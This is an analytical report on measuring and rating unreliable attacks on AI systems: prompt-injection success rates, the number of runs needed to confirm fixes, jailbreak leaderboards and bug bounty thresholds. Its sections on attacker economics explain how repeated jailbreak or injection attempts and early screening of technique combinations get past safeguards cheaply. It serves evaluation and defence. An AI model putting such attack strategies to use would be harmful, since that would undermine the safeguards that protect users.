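Several of the main official guidance documents cover parts of the record, though none was written with the e-mail finding in mind. In January 2026, CAISI published a draft for comment, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into setting objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives more detail. The draft includes the number of trials per test item among the settings, suggests reporting results for individual items alongside the totals, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

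The Princeton researchers object that the draft presents repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repetition to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks each time. They are right, but the five runs per task they used would miss an attack with an 8% success rate about two-thirds of the time. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt, and three would miss the same attack 78% of the time. So few runs can show a model's usual behaviour, but they are far too few to detect rare failures reliably.

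The International Network builds on the NIST draft. It tells evaluators to keep the logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to record the exact version of the test code. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final test. A red team that did this could easily separate the runs that led it to an attack from the runs that measured it. But the network wrote its advice mostly for tests of model capabilities, and it puts red-team testing outside the document's scope.

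In *AILuminate Security*, a paper on MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) list a minimum set of material for auditors: the seeds, the judge's configuration, hardware and software details, and a log with every prompt, response, time, model version and attack configuration. They also ask for a register of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. If someone later edits a log, its hash no longer matches the one in the register. The list has no separate entry for the number of attempts, though an auditor could count them in a complete log.

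Commercial and research tools don't always include the count in the finding. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that records each attack with a severity level, a score for how fully the target complied, the best attacking prompt and a link to the conversation. An attack that got full compliance once in 50 runs could therefore have the same record as one that got it every time.

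Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run each test item for a chosen number of repetitions, called epochs. By default, it averages the results, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. It can also calculate the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, using the estimator from Chen and colleagues, or the probability that all $k$ succeed. For yes-or-no scores, the documentation recommends the Wilson interval.

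By default, Inspect combines the repeats of an item into one score before it calculates anything else. If a team enters the e-mail attack as a single item with 50 epochs, Inspect calculates the interval from one score of 0.08 instead of 50 separate results. The team has to switch off the combining step to get an interval based on 50 runs.

The version of the testing tool also belongs in the record. In a release dated 28 October 2026, UK AISI changed the user account that Inspect uses to read files in one kind of isolated test environment. A test that relied on the old account's wider access could fail after the update, even with the same agent and attack.

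### How many runs a recipient needs

The fix team faces the same odds as the attacker in the earlier calculation. If an attack succeeds 8% of the time, ten runs have a 43% chance of producing no successes, and 36 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Since the 8% is only an estimate, a cautious team would plan for more runs. If the true rate were 2.2%, the lower limit of the interval, the team would need about 135 runs for the same 95% chance.

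"Could not reproduce" is therefore as incomplete as "works sometimes". The fix team should reply "0 of 10", which rules out rates above about 26% but is only weak evidence against 8%. If nothing relevant has changed between the two tests, the teams can also combine their counts to get 4 successes in 60 runs, or 6.7%, with an exact interval of about 2% to 16%. The failed reproduction slightly lowers the estimate and makes it more precise, but is no reason to close the report.

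Staff would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault like the one Google describes, which appears once in a hundred tries. Few people would make that many attempts by hand on a report that gave no frequency.

### Comparing two rates

Sometimes the second count is so different that chance is a poor explanation. Suppose a red team reports that another attack worked in 8 of 10 runs, and the fix team gets 1 of 10. Fisher's exact test shows how surprising that would be if both teams faced the same success probability. It takes the total of 9 successes in 20 runs as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly. If the teams made $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs and had $s$ successes between them, the probability that exactly $a$ of those belong to the first team is

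$$P(a)=\frac{\binom{n_1}{a}\binom{n_2}{s-a}}{\binom{n_1+n_2}{s}}$$

There are 167,960 ways to place 9 successes among 20 runs. In 450 of them, the red team gets 8 and the fix team gets 1, and in another 10 the red team gets all 9. Including the equally uneven splits in the fix team's favour doubles the total from 460 to 920, so the p-value is 920 / 167,960, or about 0.0055. Two identical set-ups would therefore produce a gap at least this large about once in 180 comparisons.

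More likely, something differed between the two teams' tests, perhaps the model version, a safeguard or the judge. The teams should first check that the 8 of 10 came from fresh runs and not from the round in which the red team selected the attack. If both teams kept full records, they can then compare them field by field and change one condition at a time until the rates agree.

The same test gives no evidence of a difference between 4 of 50 and 0 of 10. The p-value is 1, because zero successes in the smaller group is the most likely outcome if the two rates are equal. This doesn't show that the rates are equal, since 10 runs were unlikely to reveal a difference. Each team would need more than 200 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 8% to 2%.

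### Fixed seeds and silent updates

With a recorded random seed, a tester can replay a successful run exactly on a machine they fully control, which is useful for studying what happened. The seed does not reliably reproduce the run on a hosted model.

The team should use a different seed for each run and log them all. If all 50 runs used the same perfectly reliable seed and nothing else changed, every run would give the same result, and the team would report a success rate of either 0% or 100%.

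A seed that once produced a success is a poor test of a fix. Any change to the system prompt alters the token probabilities, so reusing the seed amounts to a new run. New runs of the e-mail attack fail 92% of the time even without a fix, so one failure after the change is weak evidence that the fix worked.

Hosted models can also change while their names stay the same. Google reports that an issue may disappear and reappear as a model's fine-tuning changes between products or over time. The International Network adds that changes by the provider can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from overall results. A success rate measured in March may therefore describe a system that no longer exists in October. Goel and colleagues call for a new evaluation whenever the model is updated, but an outside team may not know about the update.

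A team can check whether an update has changed the system's behavior by rerunning an attack that works about half the time, because a change in its rate shows up in relatively few attempts. If the meeting-invitation attack from the earlier comparison fell from 25 of 50 to 10 of 50, the p-value would be well below 0.01, and the team would know to measure its other attacks again. An unchanged rate would be weaker evidence that the other attacks were unaffected, since an update could affect the e-mail attack but not the invitation attack.

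### Confirming a fix

Suppose the developer changes the agent, and the fix team runs the e-mail attack 50 times without a success. If the rate were still exactly 8%, this would happen only 1.5% of the time. But the 8% is itself an estimate from 4 successes in 50 runs, and Fisher's test comparing that result with 0 in 50 gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the team can't yet be confident that the change made any difference. With 100 runs and no successes, the p-value would be about 0.01.

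Showing that an attack has become rare takes more runs than showing that it has become rarer. If the team wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it can turn the earlier bound for zero successes around to find the number of runs:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That means 299 runs without a success, which would cost about $36 at the price in the example record. A 5% target would take 59 such runs, and a 0.1% target would take 2,995.

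A good fix can still fail this test. A fix that cuts the rate to 0.1% has a 74% chance of producing 299 clean runs, and one that cuts it to 0.5% has only a 22% chance. The team could instead plan a longer test that allows one successful attack in 473 runs or two in 628, which would also show a rate below 1%. It has to choose a plan before it starts, because extending the test after every successful attack would lead it to approve inadequate fixes more than 5% of the time.

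If the judge detects only 90% of real successes, the team needs 332 clean runs instead of 299. A judge that mislabels 2% of failures as successes would report about six successes in 299 runs even if the fix were perfect, so somebody has to read every success it reports.

A broken test also produces zero successes, because the attack can't work if the page fails to load or the mailbox is empty. If the old version of the agent is still available, the team can run it alongside the new one under the same conditions. An attack with an 8% success rate on the old version has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 50 runs, so zero successes there would suggest a fault in the test.

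These numbers all apply to one wording of one attack. A filter that blocks that exact wording would pass with 299 clean runs but might let a paraphrase through every time. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, but in the tests described earlier, CAISI found that the strongest attack written specifically for the upgraded model usually succeeded.

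The fix team therefore needs variants of the attack, preferably ones that the fix's builders have not seen. MLCommons recommends generating several variants of each kind of attack and documenting the rules for selecting them, so that testers don't favour easy or difficult ones. Running 299 independently chosen variants once each without a success would show only that their average success rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 1% for each of ten particular variants, the team would need 299 runs of each without a success, or 2,990 in total, at a cost of about $360.

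## Why an attack that usually fails can still be a serious vulnerability

A fix team is unlikely to run 2,990 tests on an attack that fails 92% of the time unless it has reason to think the attack matters. The usual argument for taking such an attack seriously has four premises: the attacker can repeat it easily, one success is enough, failures have no consequences for the attacker, and the system is exposed to the attack many times. Each premise is true only in some settings, but they don't all have to hold. The first three concern an attacker who keeps trying against one victim. The fourth can make an attack serious even if no attacker repeats it.

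### A software flaw that works once in 20,000 tries

Ordinary software has had serious flaws that attacks usually fail to exploit for decades. In July 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed one, regreSSHion (CVE-2024-6387), in OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. An attacker who exploits it gets full control of the server without a password.

The flaw is a race condition, so it does harm only when two events coincide. If a visitor hasn't logged in within a set time, a timer interrupts whatever the server is doing. Very occasionally the interruption comes while the server is rearranging its memory, and an attacker who has prepared for that moment can take over the server.

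Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) reports that winning the race condition took about 10,000 tries on average, or three to four hours on the newest system attacked. The attack also required guessing a memory address, and the guess was right only half the time. Gaining full control therefore took six to eight hours on average, and each try had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. A red team that tried this attack 50 times would have a 99.75% chance of recording no successes.

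Qualys tested only 32-bit virtual machines with a steady network connection. It had not finished an attack on 64-bit systems, which it expected to be much harder. OpenSSH's developers, whose summary appears in RESF's *CVE-2024-6387* (2024), believed that a 64-bit attack was possible and that attackers would probably improve on the lab results.

Security researchers disagreed about how worried to be. An assessment on AttackerKB, a site where they rate vulnerabilities, rated the flaw's exploitability "Very Low" and advised people to patch without panicking. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, thought that motivated attackers targeting a particular organisation would probably spend a week trying to exploit it. Both could be right, since AttackerKB's reviewer was mainly judging the chance of widespread attacks and Datadog was describing a determined attacker with one target.

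### How cheaply an attacker can repeat

The time needed to exploit regreSSHion depends heavily on how many connections the server accepts. Qualys needed about 10,000 tries to win the race condition on each of three systems, but those systems had very different connection limits.

| System | Connections accepted | Average time to win the race |
|---|---|---|
| Debian, 2005 | 10 per 600 seconds | about a week |
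| Ubuntu, 2006 | 10 per 120 seconds | 1 to 2 days |
| Debian, 2024 | 100 per 120 seconds | 3 to 4 hours |

The limit on the oldest system was 50 times as strict as the limit on the newest. It gave defenders a week to notice the attack but didn't prevent it.

Rate limits do much less against an attack that works 8% of the time, because the attacker needs only 12.5 attempts on average. A limit of ten attempts a day would hardly delay the e-mail attack. Banning accounts is more effective. If a provider closed each account after three failed attempts, the attacker would have a 22% chance of succeeding with any one account and would need four or five accounts on average.

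In some settings the attacker gets only one attempt. For example, a scammer who knows that a company's agent will read one invoice from a new supplier may have no second chance. CAISI recommends tests with several attempts only for applications where attackers can repeat an attack, and its reasoning assumes that repeating it takes few resources.

Repetition is also useless if the success probability is practically zero. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, sent 360 dangerous requests to four leading models, ten times each, with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Anthropic's service blocked every request to Fable 5 before the model generated any text. Repeating the same request to that model would not have worked, so an attacker would have needed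 a different method.

### When one success is enough

If a single forwarded e-mail contains a password-reset link, 46 later refusals won't undo the damage. CAISI makes a similar point about one of its tests, in which a hijacked agent steals the user's largest files, deletes the originals and sends a ransom note. The attack had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because the consequences would be severe.

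Some harms, however, require several successes. Suppose an attacker has to get an agent through three steps, each with an 8% success rate. If any failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of completing all three steps in one run is 0.08³, or about 1 in 2,000. If completed steps stay completed, the attacker needs an average of 12.5 attempts per step, or about 38 in total. The steps may also not be independent, since an agent that has followed one malicious instruction could be more likely to follow the next.

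Other harms need output that the attacker can trust. Suppose a jailbreak gets a genuine answer to a dangerous technical question once in 12 attempts. The attacker can easily spot that answer if the other 11 responses are refusals, but if they are confident and wrong, only an expert could pick out the right one, and an expert has less need of the model. Code is an exception because the attacker can often run it to see whether it works. For someone who can't check the answers, a jailbreak that works on nearly every request is much more useful than one that works only occasionally.

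### What failures cost the attacker

Attackers can learn from failed tries. The Qualys researchers couldn't win the race at first. They then found a way to get more chances out of each connection, and won after about a month. They also learned from the server's responses whether a failed try had come too early or too late, and adjusted the timing of the next one, which cut the average time to win on the same system to about a week. A success frequency reported after their first few days would have been zero, and would have reflected their skill at that point more than the danger of the flaw. People who write jailbreaks can learn from refusals in the same way.

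On the other hand, each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which an attacker refused by one model tries others, and may find a weak one, give up, or generate enough suspicious activity to alert security staff.

A short calculation shows who is likely to win. Let $p$ be the success probability and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt leads the defender to stop the attacker. Each attempt either succeeds, with probability $p$, or fails and ends the attack, with probability $(1-p)d$, or fails unnoticed, in which case the attacker is back where they started. The chance of a success before the defender steps in is therefore

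$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

| Success probability | Defender catches 0.1% of failures | Defender catches 1% | Defender catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (the e-mail finding) | 99% | 90% | 47% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 20,000 (regreSSHion) | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Even poor monitoring would stop most attackers who need 20,000 tries, while good monitoring would miss about half of those who need a dozen. The formula also assumes that the defender acts before the next attempt. If nobody reads an alert until the next day, the attack may already have succeeded.

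In the e-mail finding, a failed attempt may leave no obvious trace, because an agent that ignores the hidden text carries on with the user's task. A developer could raise $d$ by having the software log suspicious text even when the agent doesn't obey it.

### Targeted and broadcast attackers

So far the attacker has been a targeted one, who repeats an attack against one victim. A broadcast attacker plants the hidden text on a page once and waits for many people's agents to read it. The expected number of compromises is then

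$$\text{expected compromises} = \text{exposures} \times p$$

If agents visit the page 10,000 times, an attack with an 8% success probability gives 800 expected compromises, even if the attacker never retries. Each user faces an 8% risk per visit, but the company that runs the agent can expect about 800 incidents. Per-account rate limits don't help, because the visits come from thousands of different victims' accounts.

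The exact interval for the 8% is 2.2% to 19.2%, so the expected number could be anywhere from 220 to 1,920, and any number in that range would be serious. An expected total is the sum of the individual probabilities, so this formula doesn't require the exposures to be independent, unlike the formula for at least one success in $k$ attempts.

Differences between pages still matter. If all 4 successes in the e-mail finding came from one of the five pages, that page would produce about 4,000 compromises in 10,000 visits, and the other four might produce none. The average across all five is still 800, but an attacker who can test pages on their own copy of the agent will publish the one that works.

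The same reasoning applies to regreSSHion. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) reports over 14 million potentially vulnerable servers exposed to the internet. If an attacker tried each server once, with a success rate of 1 in 20,000, about 700 attempts would succeed. This estimate is probably far too high, because the rate comes from 32-bit systems and from attackers who adjusted their timing to one server over thousands of tries. But even at a hundredth of that rate, about 7 attempts would succeed.

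Large exposure counts can also lead to overestimates of risk, because only exposures to an attack matter. The 10,000 visits in the example are all to a page that contains the attack. Suppose a company's agents read a million pages a day and 1 in 100,000 of those contains similar text. At an 8% success rate, the company should expect 10 exposures and 0.8 compromises a day, or about 290 compromises a year. Applying the 8% rate to all million pages would wrongly predict 80,000 compromises a day.

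The share of hostile pages is usually the least certain number in the calculation. It can also change, because attackers choose where to put their text and more of them will use an attack if it is profitable. A company that finds hardly any hostile pages today has good reason to fix something else first, but no good reason to assume the share will stay low. The number of compromises also depends on how quickly somebody removes the text. If a website's owner deletes it after 100 visits, the expected number drops from 800 to 8.

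### The cost of one success

Most of these considerations can be expressed in money. An attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average for one success, so if an attempt costs $c$, the expected cost per success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

In the example record for the e-mail finding, a run cost $0.12. An attacker with the same costs would pay an average of $0.12 / 0.08 = $1.50 per success, or between about $0.60 and $5.50 across the confidence interval. The 92% failure rate therefore protects users only from attackers who value a user's e-mail at less than a few dollars. A fix that cut the success probability to 1% would raise the cost per success to $12, which might still be cheap.

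Bans and other penalties add to the cost of each failure. If every failed attempt also cost the attacker an account worth $5, the expected cost per success would be (0.12 + 0.92 × 5) / 0.08, or $59. For this attack, that penalty would raise the expected cost per success more than reducing the success probability to 1% would.

A broadcast attacker pays almost nothing per attempt, because the victims pay for their own agents. If an attacker spent $100 on a page that agents visited 10,000 times, and 800 of those visits led to a compromise, each compromise would cost the attacker 12.5 cents.

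### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI applied this kind of calculation to jailbreaks in the leaderboard it published in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand.

They tested the combinations on dangerous requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain. Those that passed had to work on half of 24 new requests, and then on three quarters of all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI calls a combination that passes in at least one domain a universal jailbreak. The high threshold is meant to separate attacks that someone can reuse from lucky one-offs.

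| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which equals $c/p$ if each attempt tests one combination. For Grok, the figures imply a cost of about $3.65 per combination and a success rate of 6.3%, so random search failed about 94% of the time and still found a reusable jailbreak for every $58 spent. The expert's combinations succeeded 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, so a skilled attacker would need only one or two tries on average.

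According to the announcement, $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The paper doesn't support this, because a jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5. The prices also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

An appendix also estimates the cost for an attacker who wants one jailbreak in a given domain and needs confidence that it is reliable. If the attacker first screens each combination on 8 requests and confirms only the promising ones on about 100, the estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Without screening, the estimate is $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Much of the attacker's advantage therefore comes from abandoning failures early.

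### What "none found" supports

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these models resist this kind of search much better than the other two. If two models were equally easy to break, 1,000 attempts on each would almost never produce 0 successes for one and 18 for the other. The expert's 500 failures are probably stronger evidence than the 1,000 random ones, because the expert's combinations worked 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini.

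Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of random combinations is 0.3%. In a space of 100 million combinations, that bound allows up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The $14,000 figure comes from the same type of bound. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much, but their formula gives an average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If the true average were $14,200, someone with a budget of $1,500 would have about a 10% chance of success. The appendix gives the same lower limit for biology on Grok and Gemini, the two models that were cheap to break in every other domain. The limit therefore depends largely on the size of the search, and a longer search with no successes would have raised it.

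Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but they acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The announcement likewise calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

The judge was also strict. Against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If it missed the same share of a strong jailbreak's successes, that jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The effect on strong jailbreaks may be smaller, because they probably produce clearer answers that are harder to miss. Nobody could measure the miss rate on the most robust models, because the 200 responses that people checked from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no real successes.

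Because of the 75% threshold, a count of zero universal jailbreaks does not rule out unreliable attacks. A jailbreak that worked on half of all requests would not count as universal, and neither would one that worked on 8%. The threshold makes sense for an attacker who needs dependable help with a long and dangerous project. But a model with no universal jailbreaks could still be vulnerable to someone who needs only one answer and can recognise it.

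### How CVSS scores a race condition

Security teams commonly rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that the US non-profit FIRST owns and updates. The two most recent versions of CVSS treat race conditions differently.

Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) covers attacks that work only sometimes under a metric called Attack Complexity. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, explains that complexity is low if an attack works every time and high if it takes preparation or multiple attempts, as with a race condition. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), includes a flaw whose complexity GitHub had rated low. An NVD analyst changed the rating to high, giving the reason "Race Condition identified".

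Version 4.0 added a separate metric, Attack Requirements. As the security company Tarlogic explains, its value is "Present" when success depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control, including race conditions.

Checkmarx, another security company, lists regreSSHion at 8.1 (High) in version 3.1 and 9.2 (Critical) in version 4.0. Under the standard's scoring rules, an otherwise identical flaw that worked every time would get 9.8 and 9.3. The change therefore cut the deduction for having to win a race from 1.7 points to 0.1.

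In both versions the relevant metric has only two values, so an attack that works half the time because of a race condition gets the same score as one that works once in 20,000 tries. Rapid7 (2023) points out that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Organisations can adjust it with information about current threats and their own systems, but administrators had to read Qualys's advisory to learn how long a regreSSHion attack would take.

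## How bug bounties and severity scales treat unreliable attacks

CVSS scores a flaw after someone has accepted it as one. An outside researcher's report of an attack that works only sometimes may be rejected before then, because companies that pay for reports set conditions for accepting them. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts third-party prompt injections only if the attacker's text makes a victim's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. The e-mail finding fits the rest of that description, but the attack succeeded in only 4 of 50 runs (8%).

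OpenAI applies the 50% figure only to this category. For other harmful actions by its agents, it asks for "plausible and material harm" and gives no minimum rate. Jailbreaks are outside the programme, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on them.

The threshold may be less strict than it looks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes more detailed rules from OpenAI's programme. They require issues to be "consistently reproducible", but also allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. A researcher who had read only the announcement would probably not submit the e-mail finding, but might if they knew about this exception.

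The record of the e-mail finding should rule out a fluke. The agent sent an e-mail to the outside address in four separate runs, and if that address appears only in the hidden text, the agent is very unlikely to have done so for any reason other than that text. It is harder to say whether one forwarded e-mail counts as high impact, and OpenAI would decide that.

### Testing the 50% rule

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to make or who should make them. Suppose its staff try each reported attack 10 times and accept it if at least 5 attempts succeed. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would wrongly pass this test about 37% of the time, and one with a true success rate of exactly 50% would wrongly fail it about 38% of the time.

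| True success probability | Chance of at least 5 in 10 | Chance of at least 25 in 50 | Chance of at least 50 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.06% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 20% | 3% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 40% | 37% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 56% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 94% | 98% |

With 100 attempts, staff could tell a 40% success rate from a 60% one quite well. If an attack's true rate is very close to 50%, the decision stays close to chance however many attempts they make. Ten attempts are more than enough for the e-mail attack, which would pass by luck about once in 1,700 tests.

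Staff could also read the rule more strictly and ask the researcher to show that the true success rate is at least 50%. At the usual 5% significance level, that would require at least 9 successes in 10 attempts, or 32 in 50. An attack with a true success rate of 60% would succeed 9 or more times in 10 attempts only about 5% of the time, so this reading would exclude many attacks that meet the rule.

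If researchers measure their own success rates, some will repeat the test until they get a result they like. If an attack works 40% of the time and a researcher runs three batches of ten attempts, there is about a 75% chance that at least one batch will have 5 or more successes. Staff who then made ten attempts of their own would accept the attack only 37% of the time, which is a good reason for them to rely on fresh runs.

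The result also depends on what counts as one attempt. In the e-mail finding, the agent reads one page. If an attacker planted the text on nine pages that the agent reads during a single task, and each reading had an independent 8% chance of success, the attack would work on about 53% of tasks and meet the threshold. An ineligible attack would then become eligible with no change to the text. But the readings may well not be independent, since an agent that has ignored the text once might keep ignoring it, so the team would have to test this version separately.

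### The case for a threshold

A high minimum success rate makes reports quick to check. If an attack works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. An attack that works 1% of the time takes the 299 attempts calculated earlier, or about five hours by hand at one minute per attempt.

Automation weakens this argument. At the example record's $0.12 per run, 299 runs would cost about $36, while OpenAI's minimum reward is $250, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. A researcher who supplies a script and a full record has already done most of the work. Staff time is therefore a better reason to reject badly documented reports than to reject rare failures.

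Noise is a more serious problem. If one success were always enough, researchers could earn money by repeating ordinary requests until one worked. Chouldechova and colleagues got at least one success on most harmful requests this way, though at a very high temperature. A programme that paid for each of those successes would be paying repeatedly for reports of a weakness its staff already know about.

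According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI also describes the programme's goal as rewarding bug fixes, and an eligible issue must have clear recommended steps or mitigations. A high success rate helps with fixes too, because engineers can quickly see whether a change has had any effect.

### The case against it

The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls the 50% requirement "far too high of a burden", because a vulnerability can cause substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario. It proposes a much lower threshold, or perhaps accepting a single success. Its main example is a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. That example doesn't fit the rule very well, since OpenAI's 50% requirement applies to prompt injections and not to jailbreaks. The example also assumes that the group could tell a correct answer from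 a wrong one.

The e-mail finding is a stronger example. It would be expected to cause 800 compromises on the page with 10,000 visits, while an attack that works half the time on a page with 100 visits would cause 50. The bounty rule would accept the second attack even though it does one sixteenth as much damage.

A fixed threshold could also delay reports. A researcher whose injection works 8% of the time has a financial reason to keep improving it until it reaches 50%. Meanwhile the flaw stays unfixed, and the improved attack is more dangerous if it leaks. Some researchers would give up and report nothing, though others would report without expecting payment.

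OpenAI's threshold probably excludes more attacks as agents get better at resisting them. In the Gray Swan results that iAfrica reports, even 15 injections rarely produce one success against the most resistant models. Attacks that succeed half the time must be rare on such models, so many of the weaknesses that researchers can still find may fall below the threshold.

It is hard to tell how many reports the rule has kept out. The essay lists six rewarded vulnerabilities and an average payout of $250 over the previous three months. It gives robust systems as the most likely explanation for these figures, but also suggests that few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may interpret its criteria narrowly. OpenAI does not publish rejected reports, so outsiders can't check.

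In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, object that developers grade jailbreak reports themselves with rubrics that researchers can't see, and have reputational reasons to understate what they find. They want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert to judge whether a report qualifies, ideally with an independent appeal. They don't discuss the 50% rule, but by that standard it has one clear merit, which is that a researcher can test an attack against it before submitting and can dispute the result with a log.

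### Reliability across requests

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which it defines as a technique that reliably produces forbidden responses whatever the request. It sets no numerical threshold for "reliably", whereas FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on three quarters of requests. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model for testing. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to assess how detailed and accurate the answers are.

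This definition mainly concerns how many different requests a jailbreak works on, not how often it works on one request. Suppose one jailbreak always works on half the questions and never on the others, while a second works half the time on every question. With one attempt per question, both would succeed on about half of them. With five attempts per question, the first would still succeed on 50%, while the second would succeed at least once on about 97%. A participant could reasonably call the second jailbreak universal, but a grader who tried each question once would see no difference between the two.

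OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a private campaign, set a stricter condition. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat. A jailbreak that worked 80% of the time on each question, independently, would get all ten answered on the first try only about 11% of the time. For an even chance, it would have to work about 93% of the time on each question.

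Allowing retries would greatly change the odds. With 50 tries per question, even a jailbreak that worked 8% of the time would have about an 86% chance of getting all ten questions answered at least once. Any programme with this kind of condition should therefore state in its rules whether retries count, because that matters more than whether a jailbreak works 8% or 80% of the time.

Most other developers don't pay for jailbreaks at all, reliable or not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among the companies that exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says this is because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address SpaceXAI gives for model problems and received only an automated reply.

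### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Bounty rules determine which reports are accepted, and severity scales rate how serious the reported problems are. In June 2026, the lack of a common severity scale for jailbreaks became a political problem. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government cut off access to the model because of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak. The government lifted its export controls around the start of July.

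According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded from this that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks and respond to them. The company announced that it was developing a shared rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the situation to the early years of software security. If developers can't eliminate a class of problem, they need a standard way to rate the severity of each case so that organisations know which to deal with first.

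### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get an initial level.

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
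- Breadth: how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find or obtain it.

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on that axis makes the jailbreak informational and ends the assessment. The gain is measured against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

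None of the axes measures success frequency, but unreliability can affect the capability score. Anthropic lowers that score if a technique produces many outputs, of which only some work, and identifying the working ones takes expertise. The attacker then has to supply the judgment that the model was supposed to replace.

Under this wording, a jailbreak that works 8% of the time should lose points if its failed attempts produce convincing but wrong answers, but not if they produce plain refusals. Refusals also shouldn't change the ease-of-weaponization score much, because Anthropic measures it in human effort and a script can repeat the attempts.

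An assessor could easily miss this distinction and deduct points for any low success rate. The draft guards against the worst version of that mistake by making the initial level a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. One reason to raise it is an output that is severe enough on its own, such as a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique that found it is "narrow or unreliable".

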